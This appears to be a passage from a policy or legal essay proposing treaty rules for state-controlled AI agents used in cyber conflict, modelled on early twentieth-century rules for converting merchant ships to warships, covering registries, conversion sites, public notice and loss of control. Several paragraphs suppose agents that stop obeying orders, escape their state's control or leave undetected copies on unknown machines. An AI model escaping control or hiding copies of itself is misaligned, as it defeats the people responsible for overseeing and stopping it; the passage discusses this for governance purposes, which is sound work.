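Some governments might object that such conditions would turn a ban into a licence. Sir John Rees made this complaint about the 1907 convention, calling conversion a "privilege" that it had conferred on Germany, but the government's spokesman rejected that reading (Hansard, 1913). The treaty on agents should therefore state that registering an agent does not make its attacks lawful.

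**A register made in advance.** Several 2026 proposals would register or list agents, though for commercial reasons. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill, would create a federal registry of trusted agents for consumers, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The companies providing the agents would register and certify that they met the bill's duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards for organisations that use agents. These organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents did. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

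Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes three levels of registration. As Blycha and colleagues summarise it, the first gives an agent a unique identifier, and the second records who deploys it, what it is for and how much it may do on its own. The third adds a financial bond, like a privateer's. AI Frontiers describes a lighter scheme that would need no new law. A neutral third party would hold sensitive details about an agent and the person behind it, and disclose them through legal process if the agent caused harm.

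None of these schemes is designed for a government that wants to conceal its agents. Arbel and colleagues explain that voluntary registration would fall short even in commerce, because a dishonest agent can present false credentials and some of the people who deal with it would rather not know who is behind it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check their registration. In the worked case, A is both the host that prefers not to know and the authority that would have to enforce those requirements.

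Other countries could still make it harder for the agents to operate. Blycha and colleagues argue that an unregistered copy of an agent should fail a check whenever it tries to buy computing power or sell its work. They admit that this would not stop the copy from breaking into a device, and that the protection would grow only as more agents joined the register. They also want agents registered when they are created, because a late entry cannot show who authorised an agent's earlier actions.

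A treaty could turn that last point into a rule that no agent may become official unless it was registered before it began to operate. Grey's list would have worked this way for liners, and the rule would exclude A's 1,000 agents. It would also deter honest governments, because they would have to show their rivals which agents they might use in a war.

The register should list the units responsible for agents rather than count every copy. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, with human owners, that would be liable for every action signed with its key, even if one of its agents had exceeded its authority. But an unsigned action would not legally be the company's. Although that rule makes sense for contracts, it would be disastrous for cyberattacks because A could avoid responsibility by leaving them unsigned. A treaty would have to let B prove A's involvement by other means.

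**A fixed place of conversion.** For agents, the equivalent of Britain's national port could be a government data centre that A had named in advance. Before the agents became official, A would have to move all 1,000 there and shut down every copy elsewhere.

The agents' location matters little, because B can encounter the software anywhere, but the move would test A's control. If A could not gather the agents or stop the copies outside, it would have no basis for claiming to command them. A would lose some working time during the test, and its enemies would learn which building to watch. The test would also be incomplete, because nobody could prove that an agent had not left a copy on a machine A did not know about.

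A rule against changing back, like the Austro-Hungarian one, would stop A from using an agent as a soldier one day and returning it to a private company the next to escape responsibility. The rule would be expensive for companies that lent software to the state.

The rule is weak where A keeps one copy in military service and lets a company run an identical one. If the rule covered every copy, it could force a commercial model out of civilian use because one army had adopted it. Applying the rule to a particular unit, with its keys, records and current tasks, would be more reasonable. A could then start a new copy for civilian work, but could not claim that the unit it had used against B had been private all along.

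A treaty on agents could replace the vague 1907 deadline, "as soon as possible", with a duty to give public notice before the first operation. The notice would name the unit's commander and include the code for checking the unit's signature. Publishing it would cost the host state almost nothing, but most governments would hate to give up deniability.

States might accept a version of the AI Frontiers scheme in which a neutral body held the details and opened them only after an attack. They would have to agree on a body they all trusted with military secrets, and the information would come from the government under suspicion. Even full publication would not show how many agents were at work. An accurate notice would mainly help B after an attack, once B had evidence pointing to a particular unit.

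A rule in the 1958 High Seas Convention fits disobedient agents even better than Article 1 of the 1907 convention does. If a warship's crew mutinies, takes control of the ship and commits piracy, the 1958 convention treats those acts as a private ship's. By analogy, agents that no longer followed A's orders would lose any protection they had as part of its forces, and other states could ask data centres to shut them down.

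A could exploit a rule that ended its agents' official protection when it lost control of them. It could set the agents loose, wait for them to damage the port, and then announce that they had mutinied. The treaty would have to pair that rule with one that kept A responsible for the damage. This would be harsh on a government that had taken every precaution, but a government could avoid the risk by not adopting escaped agents.

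Someone would also have to decide when A had lost control. The international prize court planned in 1907 never sat. To avoid waiting for a tribunal, a treaty could require A to demonstrate at regular intervals that it could stop the agents, with official status lapsing if A refused or failed. Other states could then act on the result themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that middle-sized powers could open their markets only to agents that met certain standards. That would put pressure on a country whose companies sold AI services abroad, but less on one that only wanted the port's shipping records.
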